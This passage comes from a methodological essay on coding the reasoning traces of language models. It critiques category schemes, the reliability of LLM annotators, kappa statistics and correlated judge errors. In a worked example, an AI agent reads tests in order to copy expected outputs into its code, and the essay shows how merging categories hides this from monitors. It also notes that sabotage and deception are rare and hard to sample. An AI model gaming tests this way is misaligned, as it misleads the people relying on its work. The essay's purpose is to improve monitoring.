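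| Monitor or Read | "Wait" alone is Monitor. "Wait, the problem says..." is Read, because it has content. |
| Implement or Answer | An intermediate result is Implement. A proposed solution to the whole problem is Answer, even if the model later revises it. |

The Monitor category now covers short interjections such as "Hmm" and "Let me think", and in most cases excludes any sentence with specific content. Under this rule, the mathematician's remark that he needed only one technique to finish would probably count as Plan. A model's share of Monitor sentences is therefore a poor measure of monitoring as Schoenfeld understood it, because it mostly reflects interjections and doesn't show whether the model did anything differently afterwards.

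Dropping the paragraph level also left some sentences without a label that fits well. If a model writes "Maybe we can try small values" and then tries them for ten sentences, only the first sentence counts as Explore. The guidebook still describes the other ten as belonging to an Explore episode "at the paragraph level", but that level no longer exists, so the share of Explore sentences understates how much of the trace was spent exploring. Calculations made during a check are even harder to code, because they used to be Implement sentences in a Verify paragraph and a coder must now pick one label with no clear rule for choosing.

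The coding scheme also contradicts itself about notation. The definition of Analyse includes introducing symbols, and a note under Plan assigns "Let's denote..." to Analyse. But a note under Analyse assigns setting up basic notation to Implement, whose typical phrases include "Let's denote x=10". The intended difference may be whether the symbol receives a value, but coders have to infer this.

### Findings from 15 models

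Li and colleagues measured each category's share of the tokens written by each of 15 models. Seven were reasoning models with visible traces, five were ordinary models, and three were reasoning models whose developers show only the final response.

| Models | Implement | Analyse | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, full traces | 34–38% | 25–31% | 9–14% | 9–12% |
| Ordinary models | 41–66% | 13–23% | 0.2–2.6% | 3.4–4.8% |
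| Reasoning models, final responses only | 35–52% | 23–32% | 0.4–1.0% | 4.3–6.8% |

The gap in exploration between the first two rows is too large for labelling errors to explain. In the third row, a reasoning model's text looks much like an ordinary model's, so coding only what a developer chooses to show can mislead. The smallest model in the first row, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had a similar profile (11% Verify against R1's 10%). A small model can evidently learn to reproduce the proportions of episodes in a stronger model's traces, so those proportions alone are weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

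The researchers also found a pattern they call a cognitive heartbeat. They cut each trace into 25 equal parts and recorded where each category's tokens fell. Read was concentrated at the start, Analyse and Plan declined gradually, Implement peaked in the middle, Verify rose towards the end and Answer came last. This order is plausible, but the guidebook may have helped produce it, because it describes Read as usually at the beginning and Answer as often at the end, and GPT-5's input showed how much text had come before.

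Their evidence from vocabulary has the same weakness. Words such as "maybe" were typical of Explore, and Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the categories capture real differences in behaviour. But the guidebook lists "maybe" as an indicator of Explore, so a coder who follows it will produce a category full of "maybe" whether or not the model was exploring anything.

Another analysis looked for sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary responses. Short loops such as Explore, Monitor, Explore distinguished them best. The analysis ranked sequences by mutual information, based only on whether a sequence occurred at least once in a text. The reasoning traces averaged roughly 9,000 to 13,000 tokens and most of the ordinary responses around 1,000, so the traces had far more chances to contain any given sequence.

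Length may also affect a comparison of three methods for making a model's reasoning more concise. The researchers report that L1 removed many loops between analysing and verifying, ThinkPrune removed fewer, and a method by Arora and Zanette removed the fewest. The average trace fell from 9,897 tokens for the original model to 2,437, 4,054 and 5,312 respectively. The methods that shortened traces more also removed more loops, as we would expect even if they shortened everything evenly. The shares of tokens are better evidence that the shortening was uneven, since Verify fell from 11.4% to 7.0% under L1 but only to 9.9% under Arora and Zanette's method.

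Li and colleagues used 500 traces to test which features were associated with correct answers. A large share of Explore was associated with wrong answers, which may only mean that models explore more on problems that are too hard for them. Moving from Explore to Monitor was associated with correct answers (a coefficient of +0.41), and moving from Explore to Verify with wrong ones (−0.45). They suggest that checking an idea before it has become a coherent hypothesis is a sign of trouble. But GPT-5 often confused Monitor and Verify, labelling as Verify 53 of the 445 sentences that people had labelled Monitor. The finding depends on distinguishing sentences like "Wait" from ones like "Wait, is that right?", so it needs more reliable labels.

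### What the gold labels rest on

To choose an automatic coder, Li and colleagues compared four models' labels with gold labels for nine of the 100 problems. GPT-5 did best, with a kappa of 0.829, which is good agreement on most of the scales described earlier.

Neither study reports how well its human annotators agreed. In the first, Li and colleagues trained annotators until their reliability reached "a certain level", which they don't specify. ThinkARM describes its gold set as manually annotated but doesn't give the number of annotators or any agreement figure. It also calls the set "human-verified", which could mean that people reviewed existing labels, an easier task than labelling from scratch. Both guidebooks describe Schoenfeld's theory as "rigorously validated", but agreement would still need to be measured on a new kind of text, with new rules and much smaller segments.

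Without that figure, we can't tell how good 0.829 is. If two careful people would reach 0.95 on these sentences, GPT-5 is clearly worse than a person. If they would reach 0.80, GPT-5 has learned to reproduce one group's habits more closely than another person would, including the group's choices where the guidebook leaves a question open.

The size of the gold set is also unclear. The text gives it as 7,067 sentences, but the published tables comparing GPT-5's labels with the gold labels add up to 7,799. The smaller figure probably counts only sentences from reasoning models, which would leave 732 others. GPT-5 matched the gold labels on 86.02% of reasoning models' sentences and 89.34% of the rest. With those counts, that makes 6,079 and 654 matches, and their sum, 6,733, equals the number of matches in the tables.

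Either number is surprisingly small. Li and colleagues report labelling all the responses to the nine problems. Responses across the collection averaged 274 sentences, so nine problems and 15 models should have produced about 37,000 sentences. Either these responses were unusually short or the gold set leaves out some of the models. In both cases, the gold set may be a poor guide to how well GPT-5 labels a typical long trace.

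### Two coders with the same kappa

The published tables give enough data to recompute kappa. GPT-5's label matched the gold label on 6,733 of 7,799 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.863. Chance agreement is 0.203. Implement alone contributes 0.130 of that, because it makes up 34.2% of the gold labels and 38.2% of GPT-5's. Kappa is therefore (0.863 − 0.203) / (1 − 0.203), which is 0.829 with unrounded inputs.

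GPT-4.1 came second with 6,715 matching labels, only 18 fewer, and a kappa of 0.827. It might be reasonable to choose the cheaper of the two based on these results. The table below adds each coder's recall, the percentage of the gold labels in a category that the coder also found.

| Category | Gold labels | GPT-5 labels | GPT-5 recall | GPT-4.1 labels | GPT-4.1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
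| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 95% | 2,670 | 92% |
| Analyse | 1,407 | 1,115 | 73% | 1,561 | 87% |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 87% | 855 | 68% |
| Plan | 774 | 637 | 75% | 890 | 88% |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 91% | 562 | 79% |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 72% | 521 | 92% |
| Answer | 416 | 458 | 97% | 411 | 94% |
| Read | 289 | 295 | 90% | 329 | 95% |

GPT-5 matched 404 more gold labels than GPT-4.1 across Implement, Verify, Explore and Answer, while GPT-4.1 matched 386 more across Analyse, Plan, Monitor and Read. Kappa depends only on the total number of matches and how often each coder uses each label, so these differences almost cancel out in the score.

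Labeling errors don't cancel out in measurements of how much a model checks its work. On the same sentences, GPT-5 used the label Verify 1,249 times (16.0% of sentences) and GPT-4.1 used it 855 times (11.0%), compared with 1,148 times (14.7%) in the gold labels. If one team coded model A with GPT-5 and another coded model B with GPT-4.1, model A could appear to check its work almost 50% more than model B even if their traces were identical.

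Kappa for a single category can hide errors that run mostly in one direction. If we reduce the labels to "Verify" and "not Verify", kappa is 0.80 for GPT-5 and a still respectable 0.75 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 missed 366 of the gold Verify sentences and wrongly labeled only 73 others as Verify. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which can be better at exposing such an imbalance, is also 0.75. GPT-5 erred more in the other direction, with 152 missed and 253 wrongly added. A study that makes claims about one category should therefore report both kinds of error for it or print the whole table, as Li and colleagues did.

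A coder can also distort a comparison by missing real checks and by labeling other sentences as checks. GPT-5 found 86.8% of the gold Verify sentences and wrongly applied the label to 3.8% of the others. If these rates held for a trace in which 10% of sentences were checks, GPT-5 would label 12.1% of the sentences Verify (8.7% correctly and 3.4% wrongly). GPT-4.1, with rates of 68.1% and 1.1%, would label 7.8%. In a trace with no checks, GPT-5 would still label 3.8%.

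That last figure is close to the 3.4% to 4.8% that ThinkARM found for ordinary models, so some of them may check their work even less than the results suggest. The comparison is rough, because the published shares are measured in tokens and the error rates in sentences. The error rates also vary with the text. GPT-5 labelled none of one ordinary model's text as Verify on 50 grade-school problems, so it doesn't always add 3.8%. The difference between ordinary models and reasoning models would probably remain after any reasonable correction, but the differences among the reasoning models, whose shares range from 9% to 12%, might not.

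On the grade-school problems, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-32B, an open model, devoted 56% of its tokens to Verify, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1's share went slightly the other way, from 10% on the olympiad problems to 8%. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen checks more when the work is easy. They may be right, but all the gold labels came from olympiad problems, so nobody had tested how well GPT-5 applies the scheme to easier ones.

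GPT-4.1's bias as a coder isn't constant, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it. In the first study, Li and colleagues also tested it against gold labels, and it used Verify for 28.4% of sentences when the gold figure was 20.3%. It overcounted checks by 40% there but undercounted them by 26% in ThinkARM. The guidebook, prompt, problems and models all changed between the studies, and we can't tell from the published results which of these changes mattered. Kappa rose only from 0.764 to 0.827 and didn't reveal that the bias had reversed.

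### A classifier trained on GPT-5's labels

Researchers soon use labels of this kind as training data. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, trained reasoning models to predict how confident they were in their current answer, which made the models' traces up to 25% shorter with little change in accuracy. They then trained a small classifier to assign episode labels to many new traces, to check whether the confidence training had removed some kinds of reasoning more than others.

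The classifier was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that needs very little compute to run. It learned from 102,000 of ThinkARM's labelled sentences, each paired with the sentence before it. On another 18,000 it reached a kappa of 0.754, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as strong agreement with the reference labels. GPT-5 produced the reference labels for the full ThinkARM collection, so the kappa measures how well the classifier reproduces GPT-5's labels, not how well it agrees with human coders.

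If chance agreement is again about 0.20, a kappa of 0.754 means that the classifier matched GPT-5 on roughly 80% of sentences. GPT-5 matched the human gold labels on 86%. If their errors were unrelated, the classifier would match the human labels on about 0.80 × 0.86 = 69% of sentences, plus a few where its error happened to cancel GPT-5's. The true figure could well be higher, because both models probably make errors on many of the same sentences. It could also be lower on the new traces, which come partly from models that ThinkARM did not include. The researchers also split the data by sentence, so the classifier could be trained and tested on different parts of the same trace, which makes the test easier.

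GPT-5's occasional errors may do little harm, since a classifier trained on 102,000 examples can average many of them out. Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If GPT-5 regularly mislabels a certain kind of calculation as Verify, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the test will mark it correct because the test labels contain the same error.

Hosseini and colleagues used the classifier to compare models' traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before and after training. L1, ThinkPrune and one other method shifted the shares of Implement, Explore and Verify considerably, while confidence training left them almost unchanged. The before-and-after comparison is sensible because a constant bias towards Verify would affect both measurements and largely cancel out. The large shifts are therefore fairly credible, but the finding of almost no change is less secure, since random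 labelling errors make real differences look smaller. At GPT-5's error rates, a true fall of 10 percentage points in Verify would appear as a fall of 8.3, and the classifier's additional errors would probably shrink it further. A few hundred sentences from the new traces, labelled by people who had not seen the classifier's output, would give a rough estimate of this effect.

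## Categories taken from theory, from the traces or from a model

Schoenfeld drew his categories partly from theory and partly from his tapes. Researchers who code model traces have since taken categories from cognitive science, close reading of the traces, and language models prompted to propose them. The source matters because coders can record only the behaviours that the scheme has categories for. It also affects how far readers can trust an agreement figure, since researchers can adjust categories until coders agree.

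### Twenty-eight elements from cognitive science

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thought and groups them into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Elements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Qualities that valid reasoning has throughout | 4 | Logical coherence: not believing both that the design is stable and that it will collapse |
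| Meta-cognitive controls | Choosing and monitoring a way of working | 5 | Self-awareness: recognising that some pieces are missing |
| Reasoning representations | How the thinker organises knowledge | 7 | Hierarchical organisation: dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit |
| Reasoning operations | Procedures that build or change those representations | 12 | Backtracking: returning to an earlier design when a wing fails |

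In a 2026 revision of the study, GPT-4.1 used the scheme to code 192,212 model traces and 1,346 human think-aloud protocols. For each element, it marked the spans of text that showed the element and scored the whole trace 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). Nobody divided the traces into segments first, and spans can overlap, so one sentence can count as both verification and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards a goal). Coders therefore never have to choose between two labels that both fit. However, two coders can agree that a trace contains an element but mark different sentences as showing it.

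The researchers developed GPT-4.1's instructions using pilot recordings of 18 people who solved problems while thinking aloud. Two annotators scored each recording for all 28 elements, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores. Taking the lower score reduces false positives but misses more real instances. If each annotator independently noticed 80% of the real instances, the combined score would capture only 64% of them. Over several rounds, the same annotators reviewed GPT-4.1's labels and its reasons for them while the researchers revised the instructions.

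Kargupta and colleagues give no agreement figure for the trace labels, either between the two annotators or between them and GPT-4.1. Their only agreement statistic comes from a different task, in which two people and GPT-4.1 judged which elements research papers had taken into account. The three reached an intraclass correlation of 0.593, which the researchers call moderate. That figure is for the average of the three coders' ratings. The equivalent for one coder is about 0.33, and GPT-4.1 then coded all 1,598 papers alone. The trace labels may be more reliable than this. The pilot recordings also came only from people, while more than 99% of the traces GPT-4.1 later labelled came from models.

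### People and models on the same problems

For a direct comparison, the researchers wrote 30 problems. Ten were calculations set in a story, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases with several parties to satisfy. They analysed recordings from 236 people, most of whom solved several problems, and one trace per problem from each of 15 models. Longer texts tend to show more elements, and the models' traces were longer (a median of 475 words versus 326 for people), so the researchers adjusted the scores for length. After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were still more common in the models' traces.

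| Element (mean score, 0 to 2) | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Hierarchical organisation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The first version of the study, from November 2025, had only 54 human traces. It described people as nesting ideas hierarchically and monitoring themselves, and models as relying on "shallow forward chaining". In the revision, hierarchical organisation and verification are both considerably more common in the models' traces than in people's. The larger sample may not be the only reason for the different findings, since the problems and the scoring changed too. Still, the difference suggests that a few dozen recordings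 are too few to support a theory of human and machine thought.

Self-awareness was one of the few elements that people showed more often than models overall (0.86 against 0.80). The difference comes entirely from wrong answers, where people sometimes said things like "I am not good at this type of problems" and models rarely did the equivalent. Among correct answers, the models scored slightly higher.

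The verification figures are the most interesting for monitoring, because models that got the answer wrong had checked far less. But part of this gap may come from the mix of problems. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on the open-ended cases than on the story problems, while people's was 0.16 lower. If the models also got more of the story problems right, checking would appear to predict success even if it had no effect.

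### Is coherence a step?

Models scored high on logical coherence whether or not they were right, but people scored much lower when they were wrong. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models may write locally consistent text by default, so a trace can stay coherent even when the reasoning behind it has failed. If so, a reader who takes coherence as a sign of sound reasoning will miss many failures.

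There are more mundane explanations. Spoken reasoning often contains broken-off sentences, which a coder may mistake for incoherence. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were correct, and a coder that detects an error may be less likely to label the passage coherent. In that case, the labeling process itself would create part of the link between coherence and correctness.

The larger difficulty is that the scheme defines logical coherence as consistency *across* steps, so coherence isn't itself a step. "The design is stable" and "the design will collapse" contradict each other, but neither is incoherent alone. A coder can mark where backtracking or verification starts and stops, but can't mark a span for coherence. A score from 0 to 2 for the whole trace suits coherence reasonably well.

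This matters when the researchers analyse the order of elements, which they do by building graphs of which element tends to follow which. In the graph for people's successful case analyses, an arrow runs from selective attention (picking out the relevant details) to logical coherence. But people don't start being consistent only after they have picked out the details, so the arrow may only reflect where GPT-4.1 marked the start of a span.

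The researchers also turned graphs of successful model traces into instructions for models. The five most accurate models gained 5.3 percentage points on average and the five least accurate lost 3.6. The instructions apparently help capable models, but the baseline had no added instructions, so the gain can't show that the elements are real units of reasoning. A scheme for coding steps should keep the elements that occur at a particular place in the trace and put the others in a separate questionnaire about the whole trace.

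### Open coding

Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, developed their categories from the traces, without a starting list. They had five open models write Python functions for 230 tasks, which produced 1,150 traces, and analysed the traces by open coding. In this method, researchers attach a short descriptive phrase to each passage and group similar phrases into categories, rereading the passages as the categories change. Two experienced programmers did this for 725 traces, and an arbitrator helped them settle every disagreement.

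The resulting categories, called reasoning actions, fall into four phases: requirements gathering, solution planning, implementation generation and reflection. Some are specific to programming, such as writing a rough fragment of code or inventing a test with a known output. The scheme also has separate categories for comparing solutions before writing the code and considering alternatives afterwards. The 28 elements don't include this distinction, which someone might need to tell planning from later reconsideration.

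The annotators then independently labelled the 425 traces from the other 85 tasks, and Cohen's kappa was 0.705. They needed new traces for this test because they had discussed the first 725 until they agreed, and had shaped the categories to fit them. Holding out whole tasks also meant that no test trace was another model's attempt at a problem they had already discussed. But the same two people built and tested the scheme on traces from the same five models, so the kappa can't show whether other people could apply the codebook or whether the categories suit other models.

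The fresh traces also tested whether the categories were exhaustive. The annotators set aside any trace they couldn't classify, which led them to add a fifteenth action, Style Check, for passages about formatting and coding conventions. The behaviour wasn't rare, since one common combination of actions that includes it accounts for 52 traces. The annotators had probably read many such passages among the first 725 traces without treating them as a separate category, so even in open coding, annotators find only the behaviours they think worth naming. Adding a category also makes earlier labels outdated, and the study describes reassigning only the traces that the annotators had set aside.

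Reading more traces is an unreliable way to find rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one trace in a thousand, a random sample of 725 traces has a 48% chance of containing no examples of it. Sabotage and deception may be this rare, so researchers who want a category for them have to search specifically for examples or provoke the behaviour.

The kappa of 0.705 is also hard to interpret because each trace could receive several labels, while Cohen's kappa needs one label per item. Halim and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. A natural method is to treat every pair of trace and category as a yes-or-no decision and pool the decisions, but pooling can inflate kappa badly. Suppose one category applies to 95% of traces and another to 5%, and two coders assign both at random at those rates. They agree on 90.5% of decisions. Half of all their answers are "yes", so the pooled calculation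 puts chance agreement at 50% and kappa at 0.81. Yet kappa within each category is 0, because the coders know only how common each category is, not which traces it applies to. Several of the 15 actions appear in most traces and others in a minority, so Halim and colleagues should have reported kappa for each action.

Open coding is not free of theory either. The study's main finding is that models follow a "human-like coding workflow", but programmers arranged the actions into phases, and the phases follow the usual order of a software project. The study also defines a "pattern" as the set of actions present in a trace, regardless of their order, so the results show that most traces contain the workflow's actions, not that models follow it.

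### Categories proposed by a model

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read 100 traces on maths problems and propose types of step. They then merged the overlapping types into 13 categories, which they call ReasonType. A small classifier labels each step as a model writes it.

The purpose was to save computation. On average, the models first reached the correct answer about a third of the way through their steps and then kept writing. Steps that restated the problem or recalled a definition were relatively common before that point, while verification and final conclusions became more common afterwards. The researchers call the first two types constructive and the other two evaluative, and track the share of these steps that are constructive. If a trace has six constructive steps and two evaluative ones, the share is 0.75, and six more evaluative steps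 bring it down to 0.43. Stopping the model when the share falls far enough cut tokens by 20–50% on standard benchmarks with little change in accuracy, though accuracy fell more on harder problems.

This fairly tests whether the labels help decide when to stop, but it's a lenient test of the categories because the rule uses only four of the 13 and a few wrong labels hardly change a running total.

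Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, let models both propose and revise the categories. Their system, AdaMAST, labels the failures of AI agents rather than steps of reasoning, though one of its categories covers an agent that stops a chain of reasoning before reaching an answer. Models propose the categories from an agent's own traces, and four model annotators then label five held-out traces. If the average kappa between pairs of annotators is below 0.75, the system merges categories that overlap, adds categories for failures not yet covered, or relabels categories whose boundaries have drifted. It then repeats the test on another five traces, for up to five rounds.

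The target is easier to reach than it sounds. Kappa is calculated over broad areas of failure, so two annotators who choose different categories within one area still agree. Five traces is also a small sample, and stopping at the first success makes a taxonomy more likely to pass by luck. If the rounds were independent, a taxonomy with a 30% chance of passing each round by luck would have an 83% chance of passing at least one of five.

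Cemri and colleagues state that passing shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently, and they looked elsewhere for evidence that the categories are correct. On a collection of agent traces that experts had annotated, labels based on AdaMAST's categories agreed with the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for labels based on the collection's own hand-written categories. This is much better evidence of correctness than agreement among the four models, although it too concerns broad areas.

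### How merging raises agreement

Merging two categories removes every disagreement between coders about which of the two applies. Suppose two coders label 100 segments from a coding agent's traces. They use "Understand" when the agent reads a test to learn what its program should do, "Copy" when it reads a test to find the expected output and copy it into the program, and "Other" for everything else.

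| | Coder B: Understand | Coder B: Copy | Coder B: Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: Understand | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Coder A: Copy | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Coder A: Other | 2 | 2 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

The coders agree on 74 segments, and kappa is 0.58. Most of their disagreements are between Understand and Copy. If the researcher merges those two categories into "Reads the tests", the coders agree on 92 segments and kappa rises to 0.84, even though they are no better at reading traces. The new kappa passes both AdaMAST's threshold and Krippendorff's stricter one.

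The merged scheme is reliable but useless for catching an agent that cheats. Before the merger, at least one coder had marked each of 30 segments as Copy, and both had marked 8 of them. A reviewer could have started with those 8. Now they are in a category of about 50 segments in which an agent reads a test, most of them innocent, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

Merging two categories raises kappa only if the coders often confuse them. If the researcher had merged Understand with Other, which the coders rarely confuse, kappa would have fallen to 0.29. That is the coders' agreement on "Copy or not?", and it shows that they can't yet recognise copying. They may need a better definition or a view of what the agent did next, since an expected output that appears in the program shows that the agent copied it.

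AdaMAST aims to help agents improve, so merging two categories does no harm if the same repair fixes both failures. A similar rule would work for monitoring, where researchers would merge two categories only if both called for the same response. Researchers can also keep the finer labels and report agreement before and after merging.

### When relabelling barely helps

Low agreement can have causes other than overly fine categories. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models inferences on which formal logic and ordinary judgment often differ. For instance, standard formal systems allow one to infer "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home" from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle", but most people would reject this inference.

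Two annotators labelled the style of reasoning in 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a related model without reasoning training. They gave each trace one label: Formal, Everyday, Mixed or Undetermined. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. They disagreed mostly about whether a trace was Formal or Mixed.

They had also answered three yes-or-no questions about each trace: whether it contained explicit signs of logic, of everyday interpretation and of uncertainty. The researchers used the first two answers to rebuild the labels by a fixed rule, without new coding. A trace with only logical signs became Formal, one with only everyday signs became Everyday, one with both became Conflict, and the rest became Undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but to only 0.19 for the other model.

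Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the two models' traces are hard to code for different reasons. Annotators often saw the same signs in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently. In the other model's traces, they disagreed about the signs themselves, which suggests that its text is more ambiguous. This is plausible, but with only 34 traces, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction, so the difference between the models could be much smaller than it looks. Even the higher kappa, 0.48, is far below the level Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions.

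One of the printed examples suggests another cause of disagreement. In its answer about the bottle, the model without reasoning training mentions the environmental risks of burning plastic and the rule that if P is true then "P or Q" is true. It then rejects the conclusion because burning the bottle isn't an acceptable alternative. One annotator chose Everyday and the other Mixed. Both labels make sense if one annotator was judging which kind of reasoning decided the matter and the other was judging which kinds appear in the text. Using a single label for a whole trace makes this kind of disagreement more likely, and having annotators answer the two questions separately would remove it. Labelling smaller segments might also help, since the logical rule and the environmental risks appear in different paragraphs.

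An easy way to narrow down why annotators disagree is to have each of them code the same traces again some weeks later. If they match their own earlier labels but not each other's, they are following different rules, and a clearer codebook can fix that. If they contradict their own earlier labels, the definitions or the traces are too ambiguous to label consistently. If clearer definitions don't help, the traces themselves are probably too ambiguous for any set of categories to make a monitor's labels dependable.

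## Language models as coders

*Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud Protocol* (Ren, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can apply a codebook to recordings of 98 students. The students thought aloud in 90-minute sessions while studying ellipses for a pre-calculus course or population genetics for a biology course. The codes describe self-regulated learning, which is how students plan, monitor and adjust their own studying.

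Three research assistants first coded the transcripts by hand. They cut each transcript into the smallest segments that made sense out of context and gave each segment one of more than 50 codes. If two codes seemed to fit a segment, the assistants split it further or left it uncoded. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for mathematics and 0.66 for biology. Their final labels became the gold labels.

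The models had a simpler task, which was to decide whether a given code was present in a segment. For each of six codes, the researchers drew 50 segments per subject, half of which had the code, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every prompt told the model to act as an expert in educational psychology, defined the code with a checklist, set out five reasoning steps and included the student's five previous segments. Some prompts added two worked examples or a description of the task or course, which made six versions in all.

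| Code | What the student does | Mathematics: accuracy (kappa) | Biology: accuracy (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out answers | Eliminates options in a multiple-choice question | 86% (0.73) | 57% (0.13) |
| Negative judgement of understanding | Recognises not understanding something | 85% (0.71) | 53% (0.06) |
| Mathematical problem-solving | Works through a calculation | 80% (0.59) | 66% (0.32) |
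| Positive judgement of understanding | Recognises understanding something | 76% (0.53) | 56% (0.11) |
| Sub-goal | States a specific goal and acts on it at once | 71% (0.43) | 52% (0.03) |
| New conclusion | Combines two pieces of information into a new inference | 69% (0.38) | 55% (0.10) |

These figures are averages over the three models and six prompts. Guessing would score 50%, and because half the segments have the code, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. Ren and colleagues describe the accuracy as moderate to high, but the models did little better than guessing for five of the six codes in biology.

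The human coders agreed about equally well in both subjects, so the biology transcripts were apparently no harder for people to code. Ren and colleagues suggest that mathematics students expressed confusion in stock phrases such as "I have no idea", while biology students mixed doubt with content, as in "I'm guessing from the example they have here, that P is the dominant allele". This explanation is plausible for judgements of understanding, but it explains less well why the models missed about half of the calculations in biology, because the researchers describe calculations as sounding much the same in both subjects.

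The instructions may explain some of the models' errors. The checklist for ruling out answers required a multiple-choice question, a review of the options, an elimination and a reason for it. Claude and GPT-4o never applied this code wrongly, but in biology they found only about 15% of the real cases, possibly because short segments rarely met all four conditions. The definition of a sub-goal requires the student to act on it immediately. The models saw what the student had said before the segment but not what came next, so they often couldn't check this. The missing context can't be the whole explanation, since Claude still labelled 83% of the sub-goal segments correctly in mathematics.

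Even the best result would look worse in actual use. On a sample in which half the segments had the code, Claude recognised negative judgements of understanding in mathematics with 91% accuracy, finding 99% of the real cases and wrongly applying the code to 17% of the other segments. If only 50 of 1,000 segments had the code, Claude would, at the same rates, find 49 of them and add 158 false ones, and kappa would fall from 0.82 to 0.33. Testing on a balanced sample is a fair way to compare codes, but it doesn't show much about how a coder will perform when the behaviour is rare.

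### Shared errors

Each segment in the study received 18 labels, one for every combination of model and prompt. Whether a label was correct depended mostly on the segment (the intraclass correlation was 0.78), so when one combination got a segment wrong, the others usually did too. Some of the gold labels for those segments may have been wrong, but the pattern is still a reason not to treat several models as independent coders.

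Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if coders make their errors independently. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments is a Check, and each gets 10 wrong.

| Segments that both coders get wrong | Segments they agree on | Share of agreed labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 1 (expected if errors are independent) | 82 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |

In the last row, the coders make the same mistake on 10% of segments, so they agree perfectly and kappa is 1. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if the coders labeled independently, not for agreement that arises because both misread a sentence for the same reason. People who trained together can also share errors, but language models learn from much of the same text, and researchers usually give them the same prompt.

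Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often language models make the same errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

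The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. About 90% of the panel's errors were on pairs where at least one model dissented, so disagreement was still a useful sign of error. But rereading only the disputed pairs would have meant checking 681 pairs and still missing those 29 errors. Kohli's figures may also overstate the errors somewhat, because where the 100 people were divided, a model that sided with a large minority counted as wrong even if its reading was defensible.

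More accurate models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges that shared a prompt style were no more alike in their errors than judges that didn't. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

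The published results still favor using strong models. At the published rates, two of the frontier models would both be wrong on roughly 5% of items, compared with about 18% for two of the small ones. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models raised the number of effective votes to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

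Shared errors matter most when a researcher counts each judge's vote as a separate observation. If ten judges label 100 items and share errors, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 items from one part of their dataset and tested whether the judges preferred one set of responses. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote separately, compared with 52% when they counted each item once.

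It is unclear why models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different providers (an average correlation of 0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models grading text against a rubric agreed with one another more than with human raters. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions that the raters followed, but its data could not separate them. Because unwritten conventions would be a fault in the codebook, researchers should reread the segments on which models agree with each other but not with people before deciding who is wrong.

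### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

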